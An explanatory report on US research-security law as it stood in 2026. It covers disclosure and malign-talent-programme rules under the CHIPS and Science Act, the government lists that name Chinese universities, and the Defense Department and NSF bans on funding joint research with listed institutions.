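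Under section 10633 of the CHIPS and Science Act, a federal research agency may require a university to hand over a scientist's foreign employment contracts and talent-programme agreements. NSF now expects universities to keep copies ready. If a contract interferes with the funded work or duplicates it, the agency may replace the scientist, reduce the grant or end it, even if the scientist reported everything truthfully.

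A knowing omission carries heavier penalties. The agency may reject the application, end a grant, stop funding the scientist altogether, or begin proceedings to bar her from all federal funding. It may list her in a database that other agencies consult. It may also refer the case to its inspector general or to law enforcement, which could lead to prosecution for false statements.

The university has more protection, because an agency may punish it for a scientist's omission in only three situations: the university did not certify that it had told her about the rules, it knew about the omission and did not correct it before applying, or she owns, controls or substantially influences the institution. The third is more likely to apply to a small company than to a university. These limits give universities a good reason to train their staff and document the training, but less reason to investigate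 a form that looks complete.

Congress gave scientists some procedural rights. Before penalising an omission, an agency must, where practicable, explain its reason and let the scientist contest it. When an agency acts on a contract under section 10633, the U.S. Code requires it to prove its allegations by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than false, and to allow a rebuttal and an appeal where practicable. Preponderance is a much lower standard of proof than the one prosecutors had to meet under the China Initiative.

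The common forms also remove two defences that helped earlier defendants. Gang Chen's grant form had not asked about his Chinese ties, and Franklin Tao had made his false statement to his university rather than to the funding agency. Applicants now answer a direct question about such ties and certify their answer to the agency.

### What makes a talent programme malign

The CHIPS and Science Act distinguishes ordinary foreign talent programmes from malign ones. Under section 10631, employees of federal research agencies may not join either kind. University scientists with federal grants must disclose any programme they belong to, but Congress banned them only from malign ones. An agency may not fund a proposal if any covered individual on it belongs to a malign programme. Universities must keep members of malign programmes off federally funded projects as far as practicable.

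The definition is in section 10638, codified at 42 U.S.C. 19237. A footnote to NSF's notice wrongly cites 42 U.S.C. 19232, which is section 10632, the certification rule.

A programme is malign only if it meets both parts of a test, as the University of Tennessee's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program* explains in its guidance to staff. The first part concerns the bargain. A foreign government, or an organisation based in, funded by or affiliated with a foreign country, must offer the scientist some benefit. Money counts, and so do free travel, research funding, career advancement and honorary titles. In exchange, at least one of the following must apply, according to the U.S. Code:

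1. The scientist transfers non-public information, materials or intellectual property without authorisation, where an American body owns them or a federal grant supported their development.
2. She must recruit trainees or researchers into the programme.
3. She sets up a laboratory or company, or takes a foreign post, in breach of the standard terms of a federal grant.
4. She cannot end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances.
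5. The programme limits her capacity to carry out a federal grant, or requires work that substantially overlaps with it.
6. She must apply for and win funding from the sponsoring government's agencies, with the foreign organisation as the recipient.
7. She must leave out any acknowledgement of her American institution or funder, contrary to their rules.
8. She must hide her participation from her funder or employer.
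9. She has a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches the standard terms of her federal grant.

Under the second part, the sponsor must be a foreign country of concern, an organisation based in one, or an institution or talent programme on the Defense Department's Section 1286 list. Every university in mainland China meets this part, whether or not it is listed. The outcome for a scientist with a Chinese contract therefore depends on the nine conditions.

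Most of the items describe conduct that few defenders of open science would excuse. Items 3 and 9 are harder to apply because they depend on the terms of the American grant, so the same Chinese contract could be acceptable under one grant and malign under another.

Section 10632 adds the certifications. It also forbids agencies to adopt policies that stop scientists from giving talks, publishing uncontrolled information, attending international conferences, joining open and reciprocal research projects, or advising foreign students. This protection does not apply if an institution or talent programme on the Section 1286 list funds, organises or manages the activity. The certifications do not apply to grants that scientists received or applied for before the agency adopted its policy. At NSF, the ban covers awards made after 20 May 2024.

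### Two visiting professorships

An American chemist spends a sabbatical semester as a visiting professor at a university in Shanghai that is not on any US government list. The university pays for her travel and housing and gives her a stipend. She lectures and works with colleagues on research they plan to publish. Her own university has approved the visit, her grant terms allow it, and she can leave with a month's notice.

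The appointment meets the second part of the test because the host is in China. She also receives benefits, and the title alone would have counted as one. But she has accepted none of the nine conditions, so the programme is not malign and she can certify that she does not belong to a malign programme. It may not be a talent programme, because federal guidelines exclude sabbaticals and visiting-scholar posts that do not conflict with the funding agency's interests, as Oklahoma State University tells its researchers. She should still report the appointment and any support for her research.

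Now suppose the same university offers her a visiting professorship for one month each summer over three years. The pay is similar and she may still resign when she likes, but the contract requires her to win a grant from a Chinese government agency, with the Shanghai university as the recipient.

That clause alone makes the programme malign under item 6, even though the work is unclassified, she will publish all of it, and her American university has approved the contract. Disclosure does not help, because Congress banned participation as well as concealment. She cannot be a senior/key person on an NSF proposal while the contract lasts. If she signs the certification anyway, she makes a false statement to a federal agency. Her best course is to have the clause removed before she accepts the post.

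### Training, foreign gifts and Confucius Institutes

Section 10634 requires scientists to complete research-security training in the year before they apply for a grant. NSF and its partner agencies produced four online modules, which the SECURE Center later condensed into one. NSF set up the centre in 2024, with $67 million over five years, to share information about security risks among universities. The Energy Department began requiring training in May 2025, NSF and the Agriculture Department in December 2025, NIH in late May 2026 and NASA in August 2026.

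Section 10339B requires a university with NSF grants to report each year the financial support it receives from any source associated with a country of concern, if support from that source totals $50,000 or more from July to June. A university with nothing to report must still file.

NSF interprets the disclosure duty broadly. It counts hospitality, samples, research data and equipment time as gifts, and includes money that reaches the university through an intermediary. It attributes a person's gift to their country of citizenship, so a donation from a Chinese citizen living in California counts as Chinese. Universities don't have to report ordinary tuition payments, but they must report a Chinese scholarship programme that pays $50,000 or more in fees. NSF intends to publish much of what universities report.

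Confucius Institutes are Chinese language and culture centres that American and Chinese universities run jointly with Chinese government funding. Section 10339A bars NSF from funding a university that has a contract with one. NSF may grant a waiver if the contract protects academic freedom, prohibits applying foreign law on campus, gives the American university full control of the institute, and keeps the institute separate from the university's own Chinese programmes. The restriction took effect with the 2025 fiscal year, but NSF did not require certifications until December 2025. Under the U.S. Code, the restriction will expire on 9 August 2027 unless Congress extends it.

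Section 10636 also excludes companies on the Defense Department's Section 1260H list from taking part in the programmes of NSF's technology directorate, the regional technology hubs and the Manufacturing USA network. It does not generally prohibit grant-holders from working with listed companies.

### University research-security programmes

NSPM-33 also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run research-security programmes. The current standard is *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (2024), a memorandum by Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It replaced the parts of the 2022 guidance that dealt with these programmes. It applies to universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofit research institutes, with funding measured as a three-year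 average in 2022 dollars.

A programme has four parts. The institution must protect its computer systems, train its researchers in research security, teach export-control rules to those who work with controlled technology, and give travelling researchers security training at least once every six years. It has to keep records of their international travel only if a funding agency has decided that a particular award's risks justify it. Prabhakar let institutions build these requirements into existing programmes and told agencies to keep the administrative burden low.

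The government has been slow to enforce this standard. Agencies had six months to submit their plans and up to six more to put them into effect. Institutions would then have up to 18 months to comply. Many universities planned for a July 2026 deadline, but BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* warns that there is no single deadline, because each agency sets its own start date. In February 2026, AAU was still waiting for agencies to introduce the certification and for final guidelines on cybersecurity and travel.

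The delay gives universities time, but their certifications must still be accurate. BakerHostetler warns that an inaccurate certification could expose both the institution and individuals to liability under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money it paid because of false statements.

In October 2026 the Defense Department also ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal money, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

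### The ban on discrimination

Section 10637 of the CHIPS and Science Act forbids agencies from singling out, stigmatising or discriminating against anyone because of race, ethnicity or national origin when they apply these rules. Prabhakar told agencies to have universities certify that they protect the rights of researchers, students and staff.

Little is known about whether agencies comply. GAO examined five agencies that together distribute more than 94% of federal money for outside research, and found that none had assessed whether its safeguards against discrimination worked. NASA and NIH agreed to do so, NSF said it would consider it, the Energy Department refused, and the Defense Department did not comment. Only NIH had race data it could use for such an assessment.

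In those data, Asian scientists faced more allegations than any other group. But the auditors found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases found to involve a serious violation. This is some evidence of fairness, because if NIH had accepted weaker allegations against Asian scientists, a smaller share of those allegations should have held up. The comparison doesn't show whether officials looked as hard for undisclosed ties among other scientists. The data also omit national origin, which section 10637 covers and which matters most to a Chinese-born researcher.

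### Clear rules and uncertain consequences

Supporters of the new system say that clear rules protect researchers, and there is some evidence for this. University officials and others told GAO that disclosure had become less burdensome and more transparent since agencies adopted the common forms. Scientists can also compare a Chinese contract with the nine conditions before signing it, which they couldn't do in 2018.

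Critics argue that vague rules deter lawful collaboration. In 2021 the American Physical Society said that research-security policies were causing scientists to withdraw from international projects. Its statement came before the common forms and the CHIPS and Science Act, so it cannot show whether clearer rules have helped. But important uncertainty remains because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, neither the 2021 disclosure law nor NSPM-33 gives agencies a common way to decide whether a disclosed tie is a conflict of commitment or a security risk.

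NSF officials told the auditors that they handled such risks case by case, with measures ranging from extra training to removal from the project. NSF was testing a review process called TRUST, but had not published the risk factors or risk levels it would use. An applicant could therefore know exactly what to report without knowing how NSF would judge it. Universities tend to give cautious advice. The University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus, for example, tells its researchers, "If in doubt, disclose." That protects researchers against a charge of concealment, but it may also give a reviewer more Chinese ties to question, and some scientists will find it easier to avoid such ties altogether.

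Some of the vagueness is deliberate, because fixed definitions would make it harder for agencies to respond to new threats, and foreign sponsors could redraft their contracts to avoid them. Staff of the House Select Committee's Republican majority have also complained that the official list of malign talent programmes, which contained only five names in 2024, is "wildly underinclusive".

The two claims mostly concern different stages of the process. The duty to disclose is now fairly clear, which protects honest applicants from accusations over questions they were never asked. The later decision about a disclosed tie is much less predictable, and fear of it could plausibly deter lawful work. More precise rules would reduce that fear, but they could be stricter. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NSF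 moved from case-by-case review to a ban on projects with restricted institutions. The ban is easier for applicants to understand, but it rules out projects that a reviewer might have approved.

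## How Chinese universities are put on US government lists

NSF's ban of July 2026 depends on restricted-party lists that six departments and agencies keep. These lists come from different laws, serve different purposes and carry different legal restrictions, according to the University of California, San Francisco. Two of the lists name many Chinese universities. The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what anyone may send to the listed universities, and the Defense Department's Section 1286 list limits what the department's research money may pay for. The 1260H list of Chinese military companies and the Treasury's SDN list affect universities mainly through their partners and suppliers.

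### The Entity List

The legal test is in eCFR's *Part 744*, the government's online text of the export regulations. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that a foreign organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The organisation need not be at fault. It may count as a significant risk because its government persistently stops American inspectors from checking where exported goods ended up. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2008), which publishes the list, widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal.

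The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets any member agency propose a name. The committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait, and it adds entries by majority vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and then to the President. The committee does not have to hear from the university first, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts listings from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments.

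The public reasons for a listing are short. In March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology to the Entity List. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covers both in two sentences. The bureau wrote that they had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". It named no model, purchase or military customer, and did not explain which of the two had done what.

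A second notice published the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), is even vaguer. One paragraph covers 27 Chinese organisations, including Air Force Engineering University, the Beijing Graphene Institute and a space centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The bureau wrote that they had ties to hypersonic weapons development, the modelling of hypersonic vehicles or software for modelling weapons, or had otherwise supported military-civil fusion. A reader cannot tell which of these applies to the graphene institute. The committee may well have better evidence than it publishes, some of it classified, but outsiders cannot judge it.

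### What a listing restricts

Anyone sending a listed organisation an item covered by US export regulations needs a licence if the organisation's entry requires one for that item. The entry for Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, requires a licence for all such items, and applications face a "presumption of denial". This includes everyday American instruments, computers and software that an exporter could send to most other Chinese universities without a licence. The requirement also applies to dealers in third countries who resell American goods, and to transfers within China. The entry for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) extends the requirement to certain products that foreign firms make with American technology.

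A listing does not forbid Americans to talk to people at the university, visit it or publish with them. Export rules cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. They do not cover published information, or fundamental research under the exemption already described.

An American physicist therefore does not need a licence to discuss a published paper with a colleague at Beihang or to write another with him. She does need one to send him an American-made sensor. She would also need one to explain a company's confidential manufacturing method to him over the phone, because a spoken explanation can also transfer technology.

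### Deemed exports

The same regulations apply inside American laboratories through the rule on deemed exports. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a Chinese-born engineer who has since become Canadian is treated as Canadian. A release can be a conversation, a document or a close look at equipment that reveals how it works. American citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum are exempt.

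A professor in an American semiconductor laboratory can show a Chinese doctoral student the group's unpublished results on etching silicon, because the group intends to publish them. Confidential design data from the company that built the laboratory's etching machine are not fundamental research, so the university must check whether exporting them to China would require a licence. If it would, the university needs that licence before the student sees the data, even if they never leave the building.

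When a university is on the Entity List, the listing applies to the institution, so a Beihang graduate who now works in Ohio is not a listed party. But if a visiting scholar still works for Beihang, any technology he sends or carries back to the university is an export to a listed party. His host may need a licence for it even if the technology could otherwise go to China without one.

### The Section 1286 list

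Congress created this list through section 1286 of the defence policy act for 2019, which it has since amended. A foreign academic institution qualifies if it meets any of these criteria:

- It has a history of improper technology transfer, intellectual property theft or espionage.
- It operates under the direction of its country's military or intelligence services.
- It is known to recruit people to transfer knowledge for military or intelligence purposes, or to hide links with defence or intelligence agencies.
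- It poses a serious risk of improperly transferring research that is not public.

The fourth criterion is the broadest, since it requires no past misconduct.

The Defense Department, which now publishes under the name Department of War, released the current edition of its list on 23 July 2026. The department called this its edition for the 2025 fiscal year, which had ended almost ten months earlier. It lists 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, and Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* counts 88 of them in mainland China. More than 25 are new, according to the University of Illinois. They include Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong, three of China's most prominent civilian universities.

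The list at first mainly covered universities tied to the defence industry and a few military academies, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks. The department later added dozens of service academies and defence laboratories, and began to include civilian universities in 2025. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce Department official, told Kharon that Washington usually uses a new power first on targets that are easy to justify, and then more widely.

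The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* gives each institution's country and its name in English and its own language, but no reason for any entry. It describes no procedure for nominating or voting on institutions, and no way for a university to contest its entry. In its press release, the department said officials had confirmed that all 130 institutions engage in activities that make the misappropriation of US-funded research more likely. The department promised to update the list at least once a year.

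Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, went further. "In many cases we have documented that they are diverting US research funding," he said, as quoted by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The department published no documents with the list to support this claim, and it is unclear from his statement whether Fudan was one of these cases.

The main consequence of a Section 1286 listing is that joint projects lose Defense Department research money. The listing does not restrict exports or privately funded work, but the department warns that collaborating with an individual affiliated with a listed institution may harm a researcher's eligibility for federal funding.

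### The 1260H and SDN lists

The Secretary of Defense must publish the 1260H list every year, with a justification for each company. The list covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, engage in commercial activity, and either have specified ties to the Chinese military or certain state bodies or contribute to military-civil fusion. In December 2024 Congress added "affiliated with" to the qualifying ties and defined it to include a close informal association. The list contained 188 companies in June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

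WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the 65 additions in June included Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree. The list began as a public warning with few legal effects, but since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department may not sign or renew procurement contracts with listed companies. From June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include their finished products. An American university can still use private money to buy gene sequencing from a listed company, but other laws increasingly use the 1260H list to define which companies may not receive federal money.

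The Treasury's SDN list has the most severe consequences of the four. The department's Office of Foreign Assets Control compiles it under the President's sanctions powers. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person, and may have almost no dealings with that person. A US university could not, for example, pay a listed professor or accept a grant from a listed foundation. For many sanctions programmes, export regulations separately require authorisation for any shipment involving a listed person. A listed person can petition the Treasury for removal.

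### Who is on which list

| Institution | Entity List | Section 1286 list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | No entry known | Only its security-studies centre |
| Peking University | No entry known | Not listed |
| Fudan University | No entry known for the university | Listed, new in this edition |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | No entry known | Listed, new in this edition |
| Beihang University | Listed since 2001 | Listed |
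| Harbin Institute of Technology | Listed since 2020 | Listed |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Listed since March 2025 | Not listed |

None of the seven universities is known to be on the 1260H or SDN list. The Commerce Department changes the Entity List several times a year, so a US university should check the current version before it ships anything.

A project can be restricted under one list but not the other. An American laboratory needs a licence to send a computer to BAAI, but the Defense Department's funding restriction for Section 1286 institutions does not cover work with BAAI. The laboratory may be able to send a computer to Fudan without a licence, but it cannot use Defense Department money for joint research with Fudan.

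### Errors in the lists

University staff usually screen foreign partners by name, so small mistakes can matter. The July list misspells Xi'an Jiaotong University as "Xi'an Jiatong" and Hangzhou Dianzi University as "Hangzhao Dianzi". It also replaces the Chinese name of the Air Force Command College with the Chinese words for "institution code", apparently a column heading copied from a spreadsheet.

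The list wrongly gives "Xi'an University of Technology" as another name for Xi'an Technological University. The two are separate institutions with different Chinese names, and the Chinese name in the entry belongs to Xi'an Technological University. A compliance officer who searches only in English could turn away a partner from Xi'an University of Technology, which the department probably never meant to list.

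The entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs more than a hundred institutes, is ambiguous. It reads "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and then lists ten units. There would be little need to select affiliates if the entry covered the whole academy, and the department lists the academy's Nanjing astronomical optics institute separately. Both details suggest that the main entry does not cover every unit, but a researcher with a partner at one of the academy's botany institutes cannot tell from the document whether that institute is covered.

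The Entity List has had similar problems. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected typographical errors in 27 entries, 11 of them Chinese.

### Whole universities or single laboratories

Critics object more strongly to the breadth of the lists. When the Commerce Department acted against Chinese quantum research in May 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) named several specialised laboratories and all of the University of Science and Technology of China. One of those laboratories, the Key Laboratory for Quantum Information, has its address on the university's campus. Officials could have listed only the laboratory, but they also imposed the licence requirement on every other department of the university.

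The Defense Department sometimes lists a university's laboratory without listing the university. Its July list names one defence laboratory each at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Central South University and Shenzhen University, but none of the three universities themselves. It names two laboratories at Xidian University and the university as well. The department has not explained the difference, though there may be good reasons for it.

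China's commerce ministry called the July listings "baseless smearing" of its research institutions, according to The Standard's *China says it will defend its research institutions after US sanctions list*. Supporters of broad listings reply that military work extends beyond a single building. Kharon found that a national laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's materials school had worked on hypersonic weapons, including components for anti-ship missiles. At least five of the university's schools hold licences for military research or products. Fudan's School of Microelectronics cites military-civil fusion as a guiding goal. Fudan Microelectronics Group, whose customers include the Chinese military, signed a cooperation agreement with the university in July 2025. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List two months later.

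This evidence is considerably better than what the government has published, and the case for listing Shanghai Jiao Tong as a whole looks stronger than the case for Fudan. But Kharon's findings concern military links, while the department publicly charged that the listed institutions endanger US-funded research. A university can do extensive work for its own armed forces without taking anything from US-funded research.

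The argument for listing whole universities is more persuasive for exports than for joint research. An American company that sells a powerful computer to a university cannot control which department uses it. A mathematician who writes a paper with someone at Fudan knows who her co-author is and what they are working on, and her funder can ask her about both. Her co-author may still pass what he learns to colleagues in microelectronics, but that matters little if the two of them are about to publish it.

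### Removal and court challenges

Getting off the Entity List is harder than being put on it. The End-User Review Committee adds a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or change one, so a single department can block a removal unless another agency takes the dispute to a higher body. A listed university may ask to be removed from the list or to have its entry changed by sending the committee a written request with supporting information, but it cannot appeal the committee's decision administratively. A court challenge is also unlikely to succeed, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts listing decisions from the law under which judges normally review agencies' actions.

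The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and some organisations are removed, though Beihang has been listed for 25 years. The bureau announced removals in November 2025 after concluding from a "review of additional information" that the organisations posed no significant risk (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Within days of being listed, BAAI publicly urged the bureau to remove it (Export Compliance Daily, *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List*, 2025).

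Companies on the 1260H list have better legal remedies. In June 2026 the Defense Department removed ten of them because it determined that they did not operate in the United States. The electronics maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung sued and won injunctions in 2021 under an earlier version of the law, but in 2025 judges upheld the listings of the sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI.

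The case of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and manufactures drugs for other firms, is the most informative for universities. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the Defense Department posted a new list that included WuXi on 13 February 2026, then had the list withdrawn about an hour later. On 8 June it listed the company again with the same one-sentence justification, that WuXi was indirectly owned by one Chinese state body and indirectly affiliated with another and with the army. WuXi first saw excerpts of the internal report behind that justification after it sued.

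That report relied on three findings to call WuXi a military company. A fund linked to a state aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi. WuXi had allegedly carried out five studies, or sets of studies, with universities supervised by the agency that oversees China's defence research. A WuXi subsidiary had also taken part in one study with the Chinese army's main hospital. Two of the three findings concerned joint research. If a few joint studies were enough to establish affiliation, much of the world's drug industry might qualify.

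On 7 August Judge James Boasberg barred the department from enforcing the listing while the case continued. He concluded that WuXi was likely to show that the decision was arbitrary, because the department's justifications "stray from the record". This required finding all three grounds probably inadequate. The ruling was preliminary, but courts are extremely deferential on national security and require only evidence that a reasonable person might accept. The department removed WuXi from the list in a notice of 10 November, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security and Export Controls* page.

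A university challenging its Section 1286 entry would start with less information than WuXi had, because the department has given it no reason for the listing. If a court agreed to hear the case, however, the department would probably have to produce its internal record, as it did for WuXi.

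## Bans on federal funding for work with listed institutions

Until 2026, American scientists could usually apply for federal funding for projects with listed Chinese universities. Reviewers at the Defense Department and NSF judged whether the risk was acceptable based on the partner, the subject and the applicant's record. The Defense Department has since replaced much of that judgement with a flat ban on joint projects with listed organisations, and NSF announced in July 2026 that it would follow.

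### The Wolf Amendment

Congress had tried a ban of this kind in 2011, when Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, put a clause into that year's spending act. The clause barred NASA and the White House science office from spending appropriated funds to collaborate or coordinate "bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company" unless a law specifically authorised it, according to a summary by OMB (2026), the White House budget office. Congress has renewed the clause in later spending acts.

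NASA counts Chinese universities as Chinese-owned companies for this purpose, and applies the clause even when no money passes between the partners. It can make an exception, but must first consult the FBI and certify to Congress that the activity will not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human-rights abuses. NASA did this in 2023 so that American researchers could apply to study the lunar samples that China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back.

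The Wolf Amendment requires no evidence against the Chinese partner and restricts cosmology as much as rocket engineering. But it covers only bilateral work, which leaves room for large international teams with Chinese members, and it has never applied to the agencies that fund most university science.

### The Defense Department's 2023 reviews

The Defense Department took a different approach in June 2023, when it told its research offices to check every fundamental research proposal they had selected for funding against a "decision matrix", a table that sorts an applicant's foreign ties by how serious they are. The four factors in the matrix were foreign talent programmes, foreign funding, patents, and links to organisations on government lists.

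The table listed, for each factor, whether reviewers should require, recommend or only suggest "mitigation", meaning steps to reduce the risk, such as extra training, more frequent reports or giving up a foreign post. A tie to a listed university counted heavily against a proposal, but reviewers could still approve the project if the applicant accepted suitable conditions.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party criticized this system in its September 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse*. Its staff found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department support and had a co-author at a Chinese institution. More than 700 involved bodies linked to China's defence research and industry. In one project with funding from the Navy, the Army and NASA, researchers in Arizona and Texas worked with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong and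 Beihang on decision-making under uncertainty, which the committee connected to electronic warfare and cyber defence.

The count is good evidence that such partnerships were common, but weaker evidence that the 2023 reviews had failed. Papers appear years after the grants that pay for them, so the department must have approved many of these projects before the matrix existed. An acknowledgement may also mean only that the Pentagon paid one American author's salary. Because the staff searched published papers, they could find only research that anyone in China was free to read.

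The 1,400 papers also made up only a little over 1% of joint US-China output, if that output stayed near the 58,500 papers implied by federal data for 2022. The 700 with defence-linked partners are still awkward for the department, because it was paying for research it thought useful to its own forces.

### The 2026 matrix

Soon afterwards, on 7 January 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael tightened the department's rules in a memorandum on fundamental research. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, he barred research funding to companies on the 1260H list, ordered more spot checks of existing awards and set up a shared record of risk reviews. He also told officials to develop automated vetting and to assess cases that congressional committees had raised with them.

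In March, the Department of War issued a new matrix, the *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026). It keeps the four factors but has only three outcomes: prohibition, required mitigation, or no action.

| Factor | What the department prohibits | What requires mitigation if it happened in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | Current participation in a malign programme | The applicant took part in a malign programme, or a co-author is a participant |
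| Funding | Nothing under this factor | The applicant received money from a country of concern or a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Nothing under this factor | The applicant filed a patent from US-funded research in a country of concern before filing it in the United States, failed to disclose one filed first in another foreign country, or shares one with someone at a listed organisation |
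| Lists | Joint fundamental research with a listed organisation or its employees, or funding of such an organisation | The applicant had a post at a listed organisation, or a co-author works at one |

The ban covers institutions on thirteen lists, including the four described in the previous section and others that have little to do with science, such as the list of companies connected to forced labour in Xinjiang. In the defence policy act for 2026, Congress barred the department from funding universities for joint fundamental research with institutions on the Section 1286 list. The department extended the ban to the other twelve lists on its own initiative.

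It also banned funding for fundamental research that uses equipment from a listed organisation. An American robotics laboratory that runs its experiments on a machine from Unitree, which is on the 1260H list, could now have trouble getting a Pentagon grant, even if it has never worked with anyone in China.

### An applicant with a co-author in Shanghai

Suppose an engineer at an American state university applies to the Office of Naval Research for funding in the autumn of 2026. Three years earlier, she published a paper on battery materials with a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. She has had no other dealings with China, and her proposal does not mention the professor.

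The reviewer finds nothing against her on talent programmes but must also check whether the professor took part in one. This is hard to determine because the reviewer is unlikely to have seen any contract he signed. The department tells reviewers to look for signs in published acknowledgements, CVs and institutional websites. The funding and patent factors do not affect her, since she took no Chinese money and filed no patent with him.

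The problem is the fourth factor. The department added Shanghai Jiao Tong to the Section 1286 list in July 2026, after the two wrote their paper, but the reviewer must use the lists in force on the day of the review. The paper therefore requires mitigation. The research office decides case by case what the engineer has to do.

She should not lose the grant over the paper. The department states that co-authorship is useful evidence about a project's risks but is not, on its own, "sufficient cause to deny funding". If her co-author had been a doctoral student, the paper would probably need no mitigation under this factor, because the definition of an affiliation excludes students.

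If she names the professor as a partner in the proposal, the research office must refuse, however harmless the battery work is. An assistant secretary may waive the statutory ban for an individual grant to a university if doing so serves national security, but few battery projects are likely to qualify.

The department's assurance about co-authorship protects a scientist's past publications, but she cannot write a new paper from the funded project with the professor, because that would require the joint research that the department prohibits. She may still work with him on something else with private money, but each paper they publish could require mitigation in her Pentagon applications for the next five years.

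### The audits of 30 universities

In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American institutions to audit their existing academic, financial and research ties with organisations on the Section 1286 list and with successors to Confucius Institutes. The institutions had to assess whether sensitive research was exposed, draw up plans to reduce the risk, and report by 31 August. The plans could include ending partnerships.

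The department tied the universities' eligibility for "future federal research funding" to compliance and did not limit the audits to Pentagon-funded projects. A university that wanted to keep a privately funded exchange with Fudan now had to weigh it against its whole federal research budget.

On 19 October the department announced that the universities had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese organisations, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, credited the department with ending "dozens of dangerous collaborations", but his statement does not describe any of them. A collaboration could be a joint laboratory or an exchange agreement that nobody had used for years, so the total is a poor guide to how much research stopped or how dangerous it was.

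### NSF: from TRUST to a ban

In 2024, NSF had designed its own system of case-by-case review, the Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST) framework. Staff would ask about an applicant's current foreign posts and support, look for anything the applicant had failed to disclose, and consider whether the research had foreseeable uses that mattered for national security. NSF began with a pilot on quantum research and planned to extend it to other sensitive fields. Because the review considered uses, NSF could reach different decisions about a project on galaxies and one on quantum sensors, even if both had the same Chinese partner.

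On 8 July 2026 NSF published letter 26-022, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. The law firm Steptoe (2026) explains its terms. NSF money may not pay for research in collaboration with a listed organisation or its employees. Senior/key personnel on an NSF project may not collaborate with either on the funded work, hold a post at a listed organisation, or receive research support from one. When they apply, they and their university must certify that they comply.

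NSF's rule on outside posts is stricter than the Defense Department's. An American mathematician with an honorary chair at Beihang can still seek Defense Department funding if she accepts mitigation, but under NSF's letter she would have to give up the chair for as long as her NSF award lasts. NSF is more lenient about co-authors, because its letter has no equivalent of the Defense Department's five-year check on them.

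Even universities that few people associate with China have substantial federal funding at stake. The University of Kentucky told its researchers in *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that NSF is its second-largest federal funder, with funding worth $37.3 million in the 2026 fiscal year.

#### What counts as collaboration

NSF's letter does not define "collaboration." Steptoe advises universities to consider joint publications, visiting scholars, shared data and large projects with many institutions. It adds that the policy could conceivably cover purchases of ordinary research tools from a listed company. Applicants must certify compliance despite this uncertainty, and a university that recklessly signs a false certification may be liable under the False Claims Act.

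Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York has adopted a broad working definition of what the ban covers. Its *General Research Security Requirements* tells researchers to assume that the ban covers co-writing a paper from NSF-funded work with an employee of a listed institution, and sharing unpublished results, data or software as part of joint research. It also tells them not to assume that "longstanding publication practices" remain permissible.

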